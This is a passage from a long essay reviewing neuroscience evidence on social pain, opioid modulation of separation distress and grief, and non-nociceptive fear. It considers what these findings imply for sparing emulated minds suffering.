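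If the two kinds of pain share a mechanism, people who are sensitive to one should tend to be sensitive to the other. Eisenberger cites several studies that found this, but people with borderline personality disorder are an exception. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity* (Bungert, Koppe and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 women with the disorder and 20 without it. The patients needed more heat to feel the same pain, yet they averaged 14.1 for rejection sensitivity, against 5.5 for the others. After being excluded in Cyberball, both groups found the same heat more painful. Social pain can evidently make physical pain worse even in people who are unusually sensitive to rejection and insensitive to physical pain.

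### Is the dorsal cingulate selective for pain?

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) made a larger claim in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*. They pointed out that scientists often confuse the probability that a region is active when someone is in pain with the probability that someone is in pain when the region is active. Only the second probability shows what the activity means.

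To estimate it, they used Neurosynth, an automated database that at the time linked the words in 10,903 imaging studies to the brain locations those studies reported. They checked eight points along the dorsal cingulate. At seven of them, activity was more strongly associated with the word "pain" than with "executive", "conflict" or "salience", the main rival explanations. They argued that pattern analysis could not have established this, because a classifier trained on pain and one other task doesn't test how pain compares with any other task. The criticism is fair, but Woo and colleagues only needed to compare pain with rejection.

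The difficulty lies in how common pain studies are. Bayes' rule gives the probability that matters:

P(pain | activity) = P(activity | pain) × P(pain) / P(activity)

Neurosynth sets P(pain), the starting probability, at 0.5 for every term, so that common terms do not score higher just because they are common. A score of 0.82 for "pain" therefore means that activity is about 4.6 times as likely (0.82/0.18) in a study that uses the word as in one that does not. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledged that it does not mean an 82% chance of pain. Only 410 of the 10,903 studies, or 3.8%, counted as pain studies, and with that starting probability the same evidence gives a chance of about 15%.

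A manual check gave a similar result. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016), in *Pain in the ACC?*, examined the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of the supposedly selective points, and found that about 12% concerned pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a 2018 review, gives the corresponding figures as 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. Wager and colleagues add that the region has roughly 550 million neurons, only a small minority of which have anything to do with pain. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, also rejected the claim, writing in *Still not selective* (2015) that nothing in the database supported any of the original paper's major conclusions.

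The critics are right about selectivity, because the dorsal cingulate could have a strong statistical association with pain and still be active mostly for other reasons. The selectivity claim is also hard to reconcile with the theory of social pain, since a region that responded only to physical pain would not respond to rejection. Lieberman and Eisenberger therefore propose that the region monitors threats to survival in general, including rejection, hunger, thirst and breathlessness. They call this the most speculative part of their paper, and the evidence for it is a handful of studies in which those states activated the region.

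If the broader idea were true, it would matter more for emulations than the claim about pain, because one region would respond to several kinds of suffering that don't require nociceptors. But activity in the same region would again not show that the same neurons make them all unpleasant.

### Does exclusion activate the region at all?

Meta-analyses of the exclusion studies have given mixed results. *A meta-analysis of the anterior cingulate contribution to social pain* (Rotge, Lemogne and colleagues, 2015) combined 46 studies with 940 participants and found that social pain activated both the dorsal and ventral parts of the anterior cingulate. It analyzed only the anterior cingulate, so it could not show whether other parts of the brain responded more consistently.

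Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021), in *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, searched the whole brain in 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants. They found no reliable activity in the dorsal cingulate, and fewer than 15% of the studies reported a peak there. Exclusion more consistently activated the ventral anterior cingulate, the posterior cingulate, parts of the frontal lobes and the right posterior insula. Most of this activity matched the default network, regions that people use when they remember their own lives or work out what others are thinking. Two earlier whole-brain meta-analyses had also found no reliable response in the dorsal cingulate.

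Eisenberger gives a reasonable reply in her editorial. Cyberball is a mild form of rejection, and in the analysis by Rotge and colleagues it activated the dorsal cingulate less than other tasks did. Some participants see through the game or do not care what strangers do. She therefore argues that researchers should always ask people how they felt, and should expect a brain response only in those who felt hurt. This would explain many negative results, but it also makes the original experiment, which used the same mild game, less impressive.

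The newest Cyberball scans do not support her case. Labek and Viviani (2024), in *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, scanned 26 people with a method that measures blood flow and suits longer-lasting states. Exclusion produced no detectable increase in the dorsal cingulate, even by a lenient statistical standard. The ventral cingulate and the inferior frontal gyrus were more active than during play both when people were excluded and when they simply watched, which is similar to the awkward result from 2003. Labek and Viviani put their chance of detecting an effect at anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%, depending on the region, so their negative result would be weak evidence on its own. *Here Comes Revenge* (2024) describes another set of scans, in which the main comparison between exclusion and inclusion found increases only towards the back of the brain and near the top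 of it.

Newer studies that compare people's own rejection with their own physical pain are hard to find. *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts* (Zhang, Qing and colleagues, 2025) measured empathy instead. The 65 people in its main experiment watched videos of others being excluded or separated, and rated how much pain they felt. In a further 35 people, a classifier for exclusion was 97% accurate at distinguishing videos of exclusion from videos of inclusion, but only 59% accurate at distinguishing separation from company. Part of that gap arises because the classifier was trained to tell exclusion from separation. If rejection and bereavement differ in a similar way when they happen to oneself, "social pain" may be too broad a category.

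Research on empathy also suggests that neural patterns for physical pain are not perfectly specific to it. In *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, Li, Racey and colleagues (2024) applied one such pattern to the brain activity of people looking at pictures and could distinguish images of pain from painless ones. This does not overturn the results for rejection, because seeing an injury is closer to physical pain than being left by a partner is.

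### What would reach an emulation's social pain?

Suppose an emulated woman, copied with her memories but without nociceptive input, receives a message from her partner ending their relationship. She understands the message and remembers what she is losing. None of that information passes through a nociceptor or the dorsal horn, so removing nociceptive input does not stop her distress.

If Eisenberger is right, the message can still activate the shared mechanisms in the cingulate and insula. If the original interpretation of the 2011 study were also right, the rejection could activate the sensory regions too, and the woman might feel something like physical pain without any nociceptors. Affective dampening would be more promising, because altering the shared cells could make both injury and rejection less unpleasant.

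If Woo and colleagues are right, input removal fails for a simpler reason, which is that the neural activity behind her feeling of rejection was never part of the pain system. Precise affective dampening could also fail. Engineers might silence only the cingulate neurons that make an injury unpleasant, leaving her grief and rejection untouched. A surgeon's much cruder lesion might have reduced all of these feelings. The engineers could instead silence the whole region, but that would include neurons involved in attention, reward and movement.

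Freeing an emulation from chronic physical pain might make rejection a little easier to bear. Eisenberger cites evidence that people with chronic pain are more sensitive to social pain. But that evidence is a correlation, and sensitivity to rejection could just as well make chronic pain more likely. In any case, people who have never felt physical pain still report painful emotions.

The same chemicals could also control separate patterns of brain activity. Woo and colleagues suggest that the body's own opioids may regulate many aversive states, even if the brain represents each state differently. In that case, an intervention on opioid receptors could ease the pain of both an injury and a break-up, even though a classifier trained to detect one cannot detect the other. Unlike scans of blood oxygen, experiments with drugs can test this possibility.

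## What produces grief and loneliness, and do painkillers relieve them?

The strongest evidence that opioids affect social pain is that small doses of morphine reduce the crying of young animals separated from their mothers. The evidence in humans is weaker. Low doses of the opioid buprenorphine reduced suicidal thoughts in two small trials, but neither trial measured grief or loneliness. The evidence that paracetamol relieves social pain is poor. If opioids do relieve social pain, engineers could give an emulation the same relief by simulating the drugs' effects on its brain.

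### The cries of isolated animals

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that mammals have a brain system for separation distress, the anxious misery of a young animal separated from its carer. His group located parts of this system by applying weak electric currents to guinea pigs' brains. The currents set off the cries of a lost infant at a chain of sites running from the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain, through the middle of the thalamus, to the preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus. Because the current acts directly on the brain, the cries do not depend on any signal from the skin.

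Panksepp suspected that opioids controlled this system because separation reminded him of opiate withdrawal, which also brings tears, anxiety and low mood. In *The biology of social attachments* (1978), Panksepp and colleagues gave isolated puppies 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight. The puppies cried much less and were less agitated, but otherwise behaved normally.

In *Effects of Morphine and Naloxone on Separation Distress and Approach Attachment*, Herman and Panksepp (1978) put infant guinea pigs alone in a soundproofed box for 15 minutes and counted their cries. Without morphine, the infants cried more than 150 times a minute. Morphine doses of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 milligrams per kilogram reduced the cries by 35%, 61% and 75%, and 5 milligrams per kilogram reduced them by about 94%.

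A sedated animal would also cry less, so Herman and Panksepp counted how many floor squares each animal crossed. Doses up to 0.75 milligrams made no detectable difference, but these infants moved so little that a difference would have been hard to detect. After the researchers gave the opioid blocker naloxone, crying rose from 50 to 76 cries a minute in nine adult guinea pigs. It did not rise significantly in the infants, perhaps because they were already crying about as fast as they could.

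In a second experiment, the mother sat in a wire cage inside the box. Young guinea pigs normally spent 71% of their time beside her, compared with 23% beside an empty cage. After morphine, they spent much less time near her. Herman and Panksepp proposed that company makes the brain release its own opioids, that attachment is something like an addiction to these opioids, and that a separated infant is in withdrawal.

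Crying is an imperfect measure of distress, because a drug could suppress crying without relieving the distress. The guinea pigs' loss of interest in their mothers makes that explanation less likely, but a drug that dulled every motive would also cause this. *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation*, a 2014 review, describes a more persuasive experiment. Company normally quietens an isolated rat pup, but naltrexone, another opioid-receptor blocker, completely prevented this. The experimenters gave no opioid, so the pups' own opioids must have helped to calm them.

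### Pups without the receptor

Moles and colleagues (2004) studied mouse pups born without mu-opioid receptors. According to HealthDay, these pups made fewer distress calls than normal pups when separated from their mothers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if separation distress were opioid withdrawal, since pups without the receptor should then cry constantly. Morphine reduced the distress of normal pups but had no apparent effect on the mutants, which suggests that it calms pups through this receptor. Matthes, Maldonado and colleagues (1996) showed in *Loss of morphine-induced analgesia, reward effect and withdrawal symptoms* that morphine also needs this receptor to relieve physical pain.

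The mutants may call less because they never became attached to their mother and so lose little comfort when she leaves. Isolated mouse pups usually call less when they smell their own nest, but the mutants called equally little with clean bedding and with nest bedding. *Early Social Enrichment Improves Social Motivation and Skills* interprets this as a lack of attachment. Mutants raised by two mothers did call less when they smelled their nest, so extra mothering partly changed the response. Alternatively, the mutants may have been distressed but not called.

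This explanation reconciles the results from the mutants and the guinea pigs on naloxone. The adult guinea pigs had grown up with working receptors, and naloxone took away a comfort they were used to. The same would be true of an emulation copied from an adult, so deleting its mu-opioid receptors would probably make its separation distress worse, even though animals born without the receptor cry less.

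### Isolation as a need

Adult animals also seek company, and they seek more of it the longer they have been alone. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, separated adult female mice from their cagemates for up to five days and then reunited them (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*). Much like hunger, the need for company grew with each day of deprivation until the fifth, and an hour together satisfied it.

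Liu and colleagues then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, in the same part of the hypothalamus where Panksepp's group had evoked cries. "Isolation" neurons were active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when a companion arrived. "Reunion" neurons did the reverse, and most of them were inhibitory. When company activates the reunion neurons, they appear to switch off the isolation neurons.

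To test what the isolation neurons do, the researchers made the neurons respond to light. Mice that already had company sought more company when the light was on, and they avoided a chamber where the light activated these neurons. Silencing the neurons made isolated mice less eager for company. The neurons' activity therefore seems unpleasant as well as motivating.

These effects partly separate further along the circuit. Stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to the lateral habenula, a small region involved in aversion, made mice avoid the chamber but did not make them more sociable. Stimulating a different branch, to the arcuate nucleus, suppressed eating without any sign of aversion. Affective dampening that targets the habenula branch might leave a mouse wanting company without feeling so bad. But the experiment showed only that this branch can produce aversion, and other branches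 might produce it too.

Touch was the most important sense. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact afterwards as mice kept completely alone. In one strain, isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and running through the cloth tunnel 30 times made them less eager for company. In recordings from a small number of neurons, the soft cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons. Mice of another common laboratory strain were indifferent to the cloth.

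One of these experiments comes close to a test of input removal. Liu and colleagues bred mice without the sensory neurons that carry a sodium channel called Nav1.8. They did this to study the cells' role in touch, but most of a mouse's nociceptors also carry the channel. The mice still sought extra company after isolation, though less than normal mice did, which shows that a mouse can miss company without most of its nociceptors. Because the missing cells included both touch neurons and nociceptors, the experiment cannot show which loss weakened the need.

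The hormone oxytocin is involved as well as opioids. Neurons that release it become more active when a mouse pup is separated from its mother, and Zelmanoff and colleagues (2025) found that blocking the oxytocin receptor changed how the pup behaved towards her afterwards. Blocking the receptor in Liu's adult mice during isolation also made them seek company less later.

Tomova and colleagues (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, had 40 healthy young adults spend ten hours alone without email, social media or fiction, and on another day go ten hours without food. After the isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than before. The researchers then scanned each person's midbrain, where many neurons release dopamine, while they looked at pictures of favourite foods, favourite social activities and flowers.

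The scans give limited support to the comparison with hunger. When Tomova and colleagues defined the midbrain region by its anatomy, pictures of food produced more activity after fasting than after isolation, but pictures of people produced no more activity after isolation than after fasting. The expected increase for pictures of people appeared only in the parts of each person's midbrain that responded most to reward and novelty. A classifier trained on scans of hungry people distinguished social pictures from flowers with 54% accuracy after isolation and 53% on an ordinary day.

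A day alone is also a mild deprivation for someone who knows when it will end. In a later study, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, isolation made people lonelier, but the effect of fasting on hunger was almost twice as large. Neither study provides much evidence about grief, in which the missing person is not coming back and other company may not help.

### Psychache and buprenorphine

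The American psychologist Edwin Shneidman introduced the word "psychache" in 1993 for unbearable mental pain, which he thought arose from frustrated psychological needs and was the main cause of suicide. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. The best known, Ronald Holden's Psychache Scale, has 13 statements about the frequency and strength of a person's mental pain, each rated from 1 to 5. The scale relies on people to recognise a feeling as pain, but whether such feelings are pain is disputed.

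Panksepp's animal experiments led to a trial in people. In *Ultra-Low-Dose Buprenorphine as a Time-Limited Treatment for Severe Suicidal Ideation* (2015), Yovell, Bar and colleagues, including Panksepp, reasoned that if mental pain drives suicidal thoughts and resembles separation distress, a very small dose of an opioid might help. They chose buprenorphine, which partly activates the mu-opioid receptor and blocks the kappa-opioid receptor. It suppresses breathing less than other opioids do, so an overdose is less dangerous.

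The trial took place at four centres in Israel. The researchers screened 265 people and randomly assigned 57 to buprenorphine and 31 to a placebo, in addition to their existing treatment. Neither the patients nor the staff knew who was taking which. Nearly two-thirds of the patients had already attempted suicide, and more than half had borderline personality disorder. The dose started at 0.1 or 0.2 milligrams a day and could rise to 0.8, and the average final dose was 0.44.

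Almost 30% of the patients dropped out in the first week, which left 62 for the main analysis, with 40 on buprenorphine and 22 on the placebo. Their initial scores averaged nearly 20 on the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, which runs from 0 to 38. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 7.1 points more on buprenorphine than on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 12.0.

That difference is large, but part of it came from a fading placebo response. According to *Buprenorphine as a Treatment for Major Depression and Opioid Use Disorder*, a 2022 review, the buprenorphine group had improved by about 9 points after two weeks and 9.5 after four, while the placebo group's improvement shrank from about 4.5 points to 2. Some patients may also have guessed which treatment they were getting, since 37% of those on buprenorphine felt nauseous, compared with 13% on the placebo.

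The evidence about mental pain itself is much weaker. Yovell and colleagues measured it with a single questionnaire item, which asks whether it would feel "less painful to die" than to go on living as things are. Buprenorphine reduced scores on the item by 0.8 points more than the placebo did. The item mixes mental pain with the wish to die, so scores could fall merely because people felt less suicidal. The groups' scores for depression, hopelessness and worthlessness did not differ significantly.

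Buprenorphine might also have helped by relieving physical pain. The letter *Effects of Ultra-Low-Dose Buprenorphine on Suicidal Ideation Confounded by Physical Pain Relief?* pointed out that chronic pain is common among people who kill themselves and that the trial had not controlled for it. Random assignment should have spread patients with chronic pain across both groups, but the drug could still have helped those who took it by relieving their pain. The objection is reasonable, but pain relief probably does not explain the whole effect. The doses were below those used for pain, and only three of the 88 patients had a diagnosis of fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition.

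A second trial, published in May 2026, supports the first. Researchers at Stanford gave every patient one infusion of ketamine, an anaesthetic that can reduce suicidal thoughts for about a week. Two days later the patients began four weeks of either buprenorphine, rising from 0.2 to 0.8 milligrams a day, or a placebo. *Drug combo is the first to prolong ketamine's antisuicide effects* (Bai, 2026) reports results for 45 people with major depression, who started with an average score of 15 on a 38-point scale of suicidal thinking. A month later the average was 3.6 with buprenorphine and 8.7 with the placebo. Scores had at least halved for 78% of the patients on buprenorphine and 48% of those on the placebo.

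The later trial did not measure separation distress either, and buprenorphine did not significantly add to ketamine's effect on depression. Psychiatric News' *AJP: Hope for Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that the researchers did not assess what patients expected. Patients whose suicidal thoughts returned after the infusion might have concluded they were on the placebo and felt worse as a result. When patients stopped taking buprenorphine, their average score rose from 3.6 to 5.2 over two weeks, which is consistent with a real effect of the drug.

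Other trials are less encouraging or harder to interpret. Alkermes ran three large depression trials of buprenorphine combined with samidorphan, an opioid blocker meant to prevent addiction. Two missed their main goal, and the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve the combination in 2019. Because samidorphan blocks the mu-opioid receptor, those failures are weak evidence about whether activating that receptor relieves mental pain. Ahmadi, Jahromi and Ehsaei (2018), in *The effectiveness of different singly administered high doses of buprenorphine*, studied 51 suicidal men for three days after a single large dose. All were dependent on opioids, so any improvement might have come from relief of withdrawal.

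Low-dose buprenorphine probably reduces suicidal thoughts for a few weeks in some people. Neither placebo-controlled trial recruited people because they were bereaved or lonely, so the drug's effect on grief is still a guess. The trials also don't show that the mu-opioid receptor is responsible, because buprenorphine blocks the kappa receptor too.

### Rejection, paracetamol and naltrexone

The brain also seems to release its own opioids when someone is rejected. David Hsu and colleagues (2013) injected 18 healthy adults with a radioactive tracer that attaches to mu-opioid receptors. Opioids released by the brain occupy some of these receptors, so less tracer can attach. In the scanner, the volunteers were told that people whose dating profiles they liked were not interested in them. The volunteers knew beforehand that the profiles and rejections were invented, but the scans still indicated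 opioid release. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals*, a 2026 review, lists the amygdala, the ventral striatum, the middle of the thalamus and the lowest part of the anterior cingulate among the regions involved.

Opioid release during rejection probably eases the hurt. Opioids generally do, and Hsu's group later found less release in people with depression, who also recovered more slowly from the rejection. But the scans show only that the receptors are active when someone is rejected. Testing what effect this activity has requires a drug that acts on the receptors.

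Paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the United States) has had more publicity. In *Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain* (2010), DeWall and colleagues gave 62 volunteers paracetamol or a placebo every day for three weeks and asked them each evening how hurt they felt. Hurt feelings declined only in the paracetamol group. In a second experiment, volunteers took a higher dose of paracetamol or a placebo for three weeks, then played Cyberball in a scanner. The dorsal cingulate responded less to exclusion in those who had taken paracetamol.

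In *Suffering from the pain of social rejection?* (2010), the blogger Neurocritic pointed out that the paracetamol group in the second experiment did not report feeling less hurt by the game. Their weaker response in the dorsal cingulate is therefore poor evidence of relief.

Later results are mixed. A 20-day trial by George Slavich and colleagues (2019) found that paracetamol reduced social pain, but only in people who felt forgiving towards those who had hurt them. The researchers suggested in a Neuroscience News interview, *Acetaminophen and forgiveness may alleviate emotional and physical pain of exclusion*, that the drug and forgiveness work in different ways. An effect confined to forgiving people does not really replicate DeWall's. Garrison, McDonald and colleagues, in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, found that a standard dose did not reliably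 change the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures or negative feedback. They did not study rejection, so this is only indirect evidence against the drug's effect on social pain. A large, close replication of the original three-week experiment is hard to find.

Paracetamol also provides little evidence about opioids. It is not an opioid, and although it acts mainly in the brain and spinal cord, nobody is sure how. Naltrexone is more informative because it blocks opioid receptors directly. Tristen Inagaki and colleagues (2016), in *Opioids and Social Bonding*, found that volunteers felt less connected to other people while taking naltrexone than while taking a placebo. This is consistent with the rat pups that were no longer comforted by company. But it is evidence about the pleasure of closeness, and people can feel less close to their families without feeling lonelier.

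### Relief by opioids does not make loneliness a pain

Together, these experiments make it likely that opioid signalling modulates social distress. The animal evidence is strong, and the human evidence supports the same conclusion. But the experiments barely support the separate claim that social distress is a form of pain. Opioids also relieve coughs and diarrhoea, so relief by opioids doesn't show that a condition is a form of pain.

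The doses of morphine involved are a reason to doubt that social distress is pain. According to Yovell and colleagues, morphine reduces separation cries at 0.125 milligrams per kilogram, less than half of the painkilling dose. If morphine reduced the cries by relieving pain, one might expect it to take a painkilling dose. The argument is not decisive, since one kind of pain could be more sensitive to opioids than another. Combined with the separate brain patterns for heat and heartbreak, the lower dose makes it more plausible that pain and social distress share a chemical control than that they share a feeling.

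To spare an emulation social distress, we only need to know that opioids modulate it. A drug that relieves loneliness is useful whether or not loneliness counts as pain. But anyone who promises a "pain-free" emulation should say whether they mean it will also be free of loneliness.

### Giving an opioid to software

When a mu-opioid drug binds to a neuron's receptors, the neuron becomes less likely to fire and releases less transmitter. Software could imitate this by making the same cells less excitable. Unlike removing inputs, this would act inside the brain, so it might ease separation distress, hurt feelings and breathlessness as well as physical pain, though opioids can also make people itch.

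Nobody knows exactly which cells the engineers would have to change. Liu and colleagues found the gene for the mu-opioid receptor active in reward neurons that respond to reunion, but they did not report giving the mice opioids or testing opioids on the isolation neurons. Panksepp's drug experiments and the Dulac laboratory's circuit therefore do not yet provide a single explanation. With a complete map of the opioid receptors, the engineers could still imitate the drug by changing every cell that has them, but they would also reproduce its side effects.

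Whether an emulation develops tolerance depends on what else the engineers copy. With repeated doses, living neurons adjust their receptors and internal chemistry, so the same dose has less effect. When the drug stops, the adjusted neurons are overactive, and withdrawal begins. A detailed emulation would reproduce both tolerance and withdrawal. If Panksepp is right, withdrawal would feel much like the loneliness the drug was supposed to relieve. An emulation with fixed receptors might never develop tolerance in this way, though its synapses could still adapt if the software allows learning. Engineers could also restore a copy saved before the first dose, but that copy would remember nothing that happened since.

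Blunted attachment may be harder to avoid, because it may be part of how the drug works. The guinea pigs on morphine cried less for their mothers and spent less time with them. *Why Do Birds Flock?*, a review of opioids and social behaviour, reports that drugs of this type also reduce the time rats spend near other rats. One interpretation is that the drug replaces the reward of company. An emulation on a permanent dose might be content alone and indifferent to visitors.

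If a mouse that lived with its sisters were copied and the emulation run alone, no other mouse would touch it, so its isolation neurons should become active within minutes and stay active, with or without nociceptors. If the emulation ran ten times faster than a living mouse, it would go through five days of isolation in 12 hours, and a technician who left it running overnight might not think of it as isolated.

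For this mouse, company is a better remedy than an opioid. The engineers could also run its sisters or a second copy of the mouse, provided the virtual bodies can feel each other's touch. If that takes too much computing power, they could give it something soft to run through, or feed the signals of gentle touch straight into its brain. The cloth tunnel worked in only one of the two strains tested, so they would need to check that the isolation neurons stopped firing. They should also take care when deleting nociceptors, because removing neurons for gentle touch as well could leave an emulated mouse unable to get comfort from its companions. When Liu and colleagues temporarily dulled touch in normal mice just before a reunion, the mice took longer to satisfy their need for company.

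An emulation of a woman might wake without a body in a company's data centre, unable to contact her family. She might be lonely in something like the way the mouse is, because no one touches her. She would also understand what had happened, and might grieve for her husband even if he were alive and living with the original woman. Soft touch or conversation with the staff might reduce her loneliness, but would not restore her marriage.

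A simulated dose of buprenorphine might make the first weeks more bearable, and if she were suicidal, the two trials would be a reason to offer it. But the trials lasted only about a month, and her separation might be permanent. The drug might also make her care less about her husband, in which case it would reduce her suffering by taking away something she valued. The company should let her call home before offering the drug, and should then leave the decision to her, because some people would accept that loss and others would refuse.

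## Can fear and panic arise without any pain signal?

Fear and panic can both arise without any pain signal. Sights, sounds, smells and changes inside the body all trigger fear, mostly along routes that do not involve nociceptors. An emulated mouse without nociceptors could not learn to fear something because it hurt, but it could still feel terror and learn to fear whatever came just before the terror. Silencing a single "fear centre" would not prevent this either, because people with severe damage to the amygdala, the best-known candidate, can still panic.

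### Threats that have never hurt

Some fears are innate. Mice, for example, fear a dark shape that grows quickly overhead, like a swooping bird. In *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning*, Han, Suh and Han (2025) showed ten mice a disc that expanded from 5 to 35 degrees of visual angle in 0.3 seconds. Eight froze immediately, and two ran before freezing. A flickering pattern did not make mice freeze, so they were probably reacting to the apparent approach rather than just to a change in light.

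Signals from the eye go directly to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Some of its neurons respond to looming shapes, and activating them speeds up the heart. Predator smells take other routes. Researchers have linked fear learning from these smells to parts of the amygdala, the hippocampus and the posterior insula, though the results vary by smell.

The periaqueductal grey, where Panksepp's group evoked separation cries, organises freezing, fighting and flight. Wang, Schuette and colleagues (2021) found that a connection from the hypothalamus to this region controls how vigorously mice escape (*Dorsal premammillary projection to periaqueductal gray controls escape vigor from innate and conditioned threats*). According to *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning to Life Threatening Events*, one part of the region responds to signs of a predator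 and to low oxygen, as well as to pain from the heart. The periaqueductal grey also receives nociceptive signals, but it can evidently respond without them.

### What people feel when surgeons stimulate these regions

Freezing shows that a mouse has detected a threat, but not what the mouse feels. Surgeons sometimes stimulate the same regions in awake patients, who can describe their feelings. *Panic Disorder* (Del-Ben and Graeff, 2009) reviews reports from patients whose periaqueductal grey was stimulated. They felt terror or impending death and wanted to flee. Their hearts pounded, and they either stopped breathing or breathed too fast. *Evidence That the Periaqueductal Gray Matter Mediates the Facilitation of Panic-Like Reactions* (Quintino-dos-Santos, Müller and colleagues, 2014) quotes one patient who said "somebody is now chasing me, I'm trying to escape from him". Other patients felt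 that they were smothering. Such reports are rare and many are decades old, but they are unusually direct evidence that fear can begin inside the brain.

Stimulating the amygdala has less consistent effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stimulated it in 48 people with epilepsy for *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* (2023). After excluding responses that resembled a patient's usual seizures or came with abnormal electrical activity, they counted 25 emotional responses, in only eight patients. Of these, 22 were negative, including fear, anxiety, disgust and grief, and three were positive. Fear was more dominant in an earlier series by Meletti and colleagues, who stimulated the temporal lobe, which contains the amygdala. Fear made up 84% of the emotional responses in that series, according to *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex*.

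In a smaller study at Emory University, only two of nine people noticed when researchers stimulated their amygdala. One said it was terrifying, as if someone had unleashed a dog on him. He also said it was fun, because he recognised the bodily feelings of fear but knew there was no dog. How bad such a feeling is may therefore depend partly on what the person believes is happening.

In *Electrical stimulation studies of emotion*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett warns against using these experiments to assign emotions to particular places in the brain. Stimulating one region has different effects in different people, and some emotions arise from regions nobody considers emotional. She is right that the experiments don't locate fear in the amygdala, but they do show that a person can feel afraid when nothing has happened to the body.

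### Learning without a shock

Much of what scientists know about learned fear comes from fear conditioning. An experimenter plays a neutral tone and then does something unpleasant to the animal, usually shocking its feet. After a few pairings, the animal freezes when it hears the tone. An emulated mouse without nociceptors might feel the shock as a buzz or not at all, so it would have little reason to fear the tone. Input removal would also keep it from learning, through injury, to avoid a hot surface or a sharp edge.

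Other unpleasant events can replace the shock. Del-Ben and Graeff describe a test that uses a burst of loud white noise. Volunteers hear ten neutral tones, then a tone paired with the noise, then ten more neutral tones, while electrodes on the skin measure how much they sweat.

Han and colleagues used the looming disc in the same way. They played a 20-second tone to mice and showed them the disc as the tone ended. After five pairings, but not after one or two, the mice froze when they heard the tone in a different box. Mice that saw the disc many times in one session eventually froze less. Mice can therefore learn fear from something they have only seen, although the effect of the disc may fade if nothing follows it.

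The evidence that suffocation can replace the shock is more indirect. Researchers have used electrical stimulation of the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a region that responds to low oxygen, as the unpleasant event in conditioning experiments. Panic disorder may offer another example. Panic attacks often include a feeling of smothering, and Del-Ben and Graeff report that about two-thirds of people with the disorder also develop agoraphobia, a fear of places that would be hard to leave during an attack. These people seem to have learned the fear from attacks that did not injure them, though some may have been prone to both conditions from the start.

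An emulated mouse without nociceptors may still freeze before a hand touches it to pinch its tail, because the hand comes down from above like a predator. If the software plays a sound whenever someone reaches into the virtual cage, the mouse may learn to fear the sound too.

### One alarm for painful and painless threats

Painful and visual threats act on some of the same neurons. These neurons contain a molecule called calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP) and lie in the parabrachial nucleus, the brainstem relay for much of the unpleasantness of pain. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes them as a general alarm system. *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* lists shocks, pinches and heat among the things that activate them, but also drugs that make animals feel ill, hormones released after a meal, and cancer. As that title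 suggests, many responses to danger do not require CGRP itself, so deleting it from an emulation would probably not disable this alarm system.

*Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat* (Pyeon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that these neurons influence active defence as well as freezing in animals confronted with a robot programmed to behave like a predator. Han and colleagues found that a looming disc activated the neurons for about a minute, whereas a flickering pattern had no such effect. When they blocked the neurons with a toxin, mice still froze at the disc but no longer learned to fear the tone that came with it.

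Signals about the disc reached the alarm neurons through the posterior insula. When the researchers silenced the insula's connection to the parabrachial nucleus, mice stopped learning from the disc but still learned from a shock. Surprisingly, silencing the connection prevented learning when it was done in the intervals between discs, but not while the disc was visible. This suggests that mice learn from an unpleasant state that outlasts the sight of the disc.

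Activating the same connection in one part of a chamber made mice avoid that part. It also made them fear a tone, although they had seen no disc and received no shock. Mice can apparently enter this state without a wound or a visible threat.

In an emulation, deleting the projection neurons of the dorsal horn would cut the spinal input to the alarm neurons but leave their input from the insula intact. Silencing the alarm neurons themselves would have a larger effect, because mice need them to learn from shocks and visual threats, but it would not stop innate freezing. In *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning by parabrachial CGRP neurons*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2020) also showed that the neurons' projections have different functions, so silencing only one might prevent an immediate reaction but not learning, or the reverse.

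### Panic without a working amygdala

S.M. is an American woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that has destroyed much of her amygdala on both sides. She shows little or no fear of snakes, spiders, horror films or haunted houses, and according to researchers, she showed the same lack of fear when someone held her up at knifepoint. Her case helped make the amygdala famous as the brain's fear centre.

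In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested whether S.M. and two other women with the disease would fear a threat from inside the body. Each woman took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can cause a feeling of suffocation and up to a minute of panic. The researchers expected the women to stay calm, because earlier work in mice had shown that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

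All three women panicked, and S.M. felt fear for the first time since childhood. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that they gasped, tried to tear off their masks and later said the experience was completely new to them. They told the researchers they had been afraid of suffocating and dying, according to Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013).

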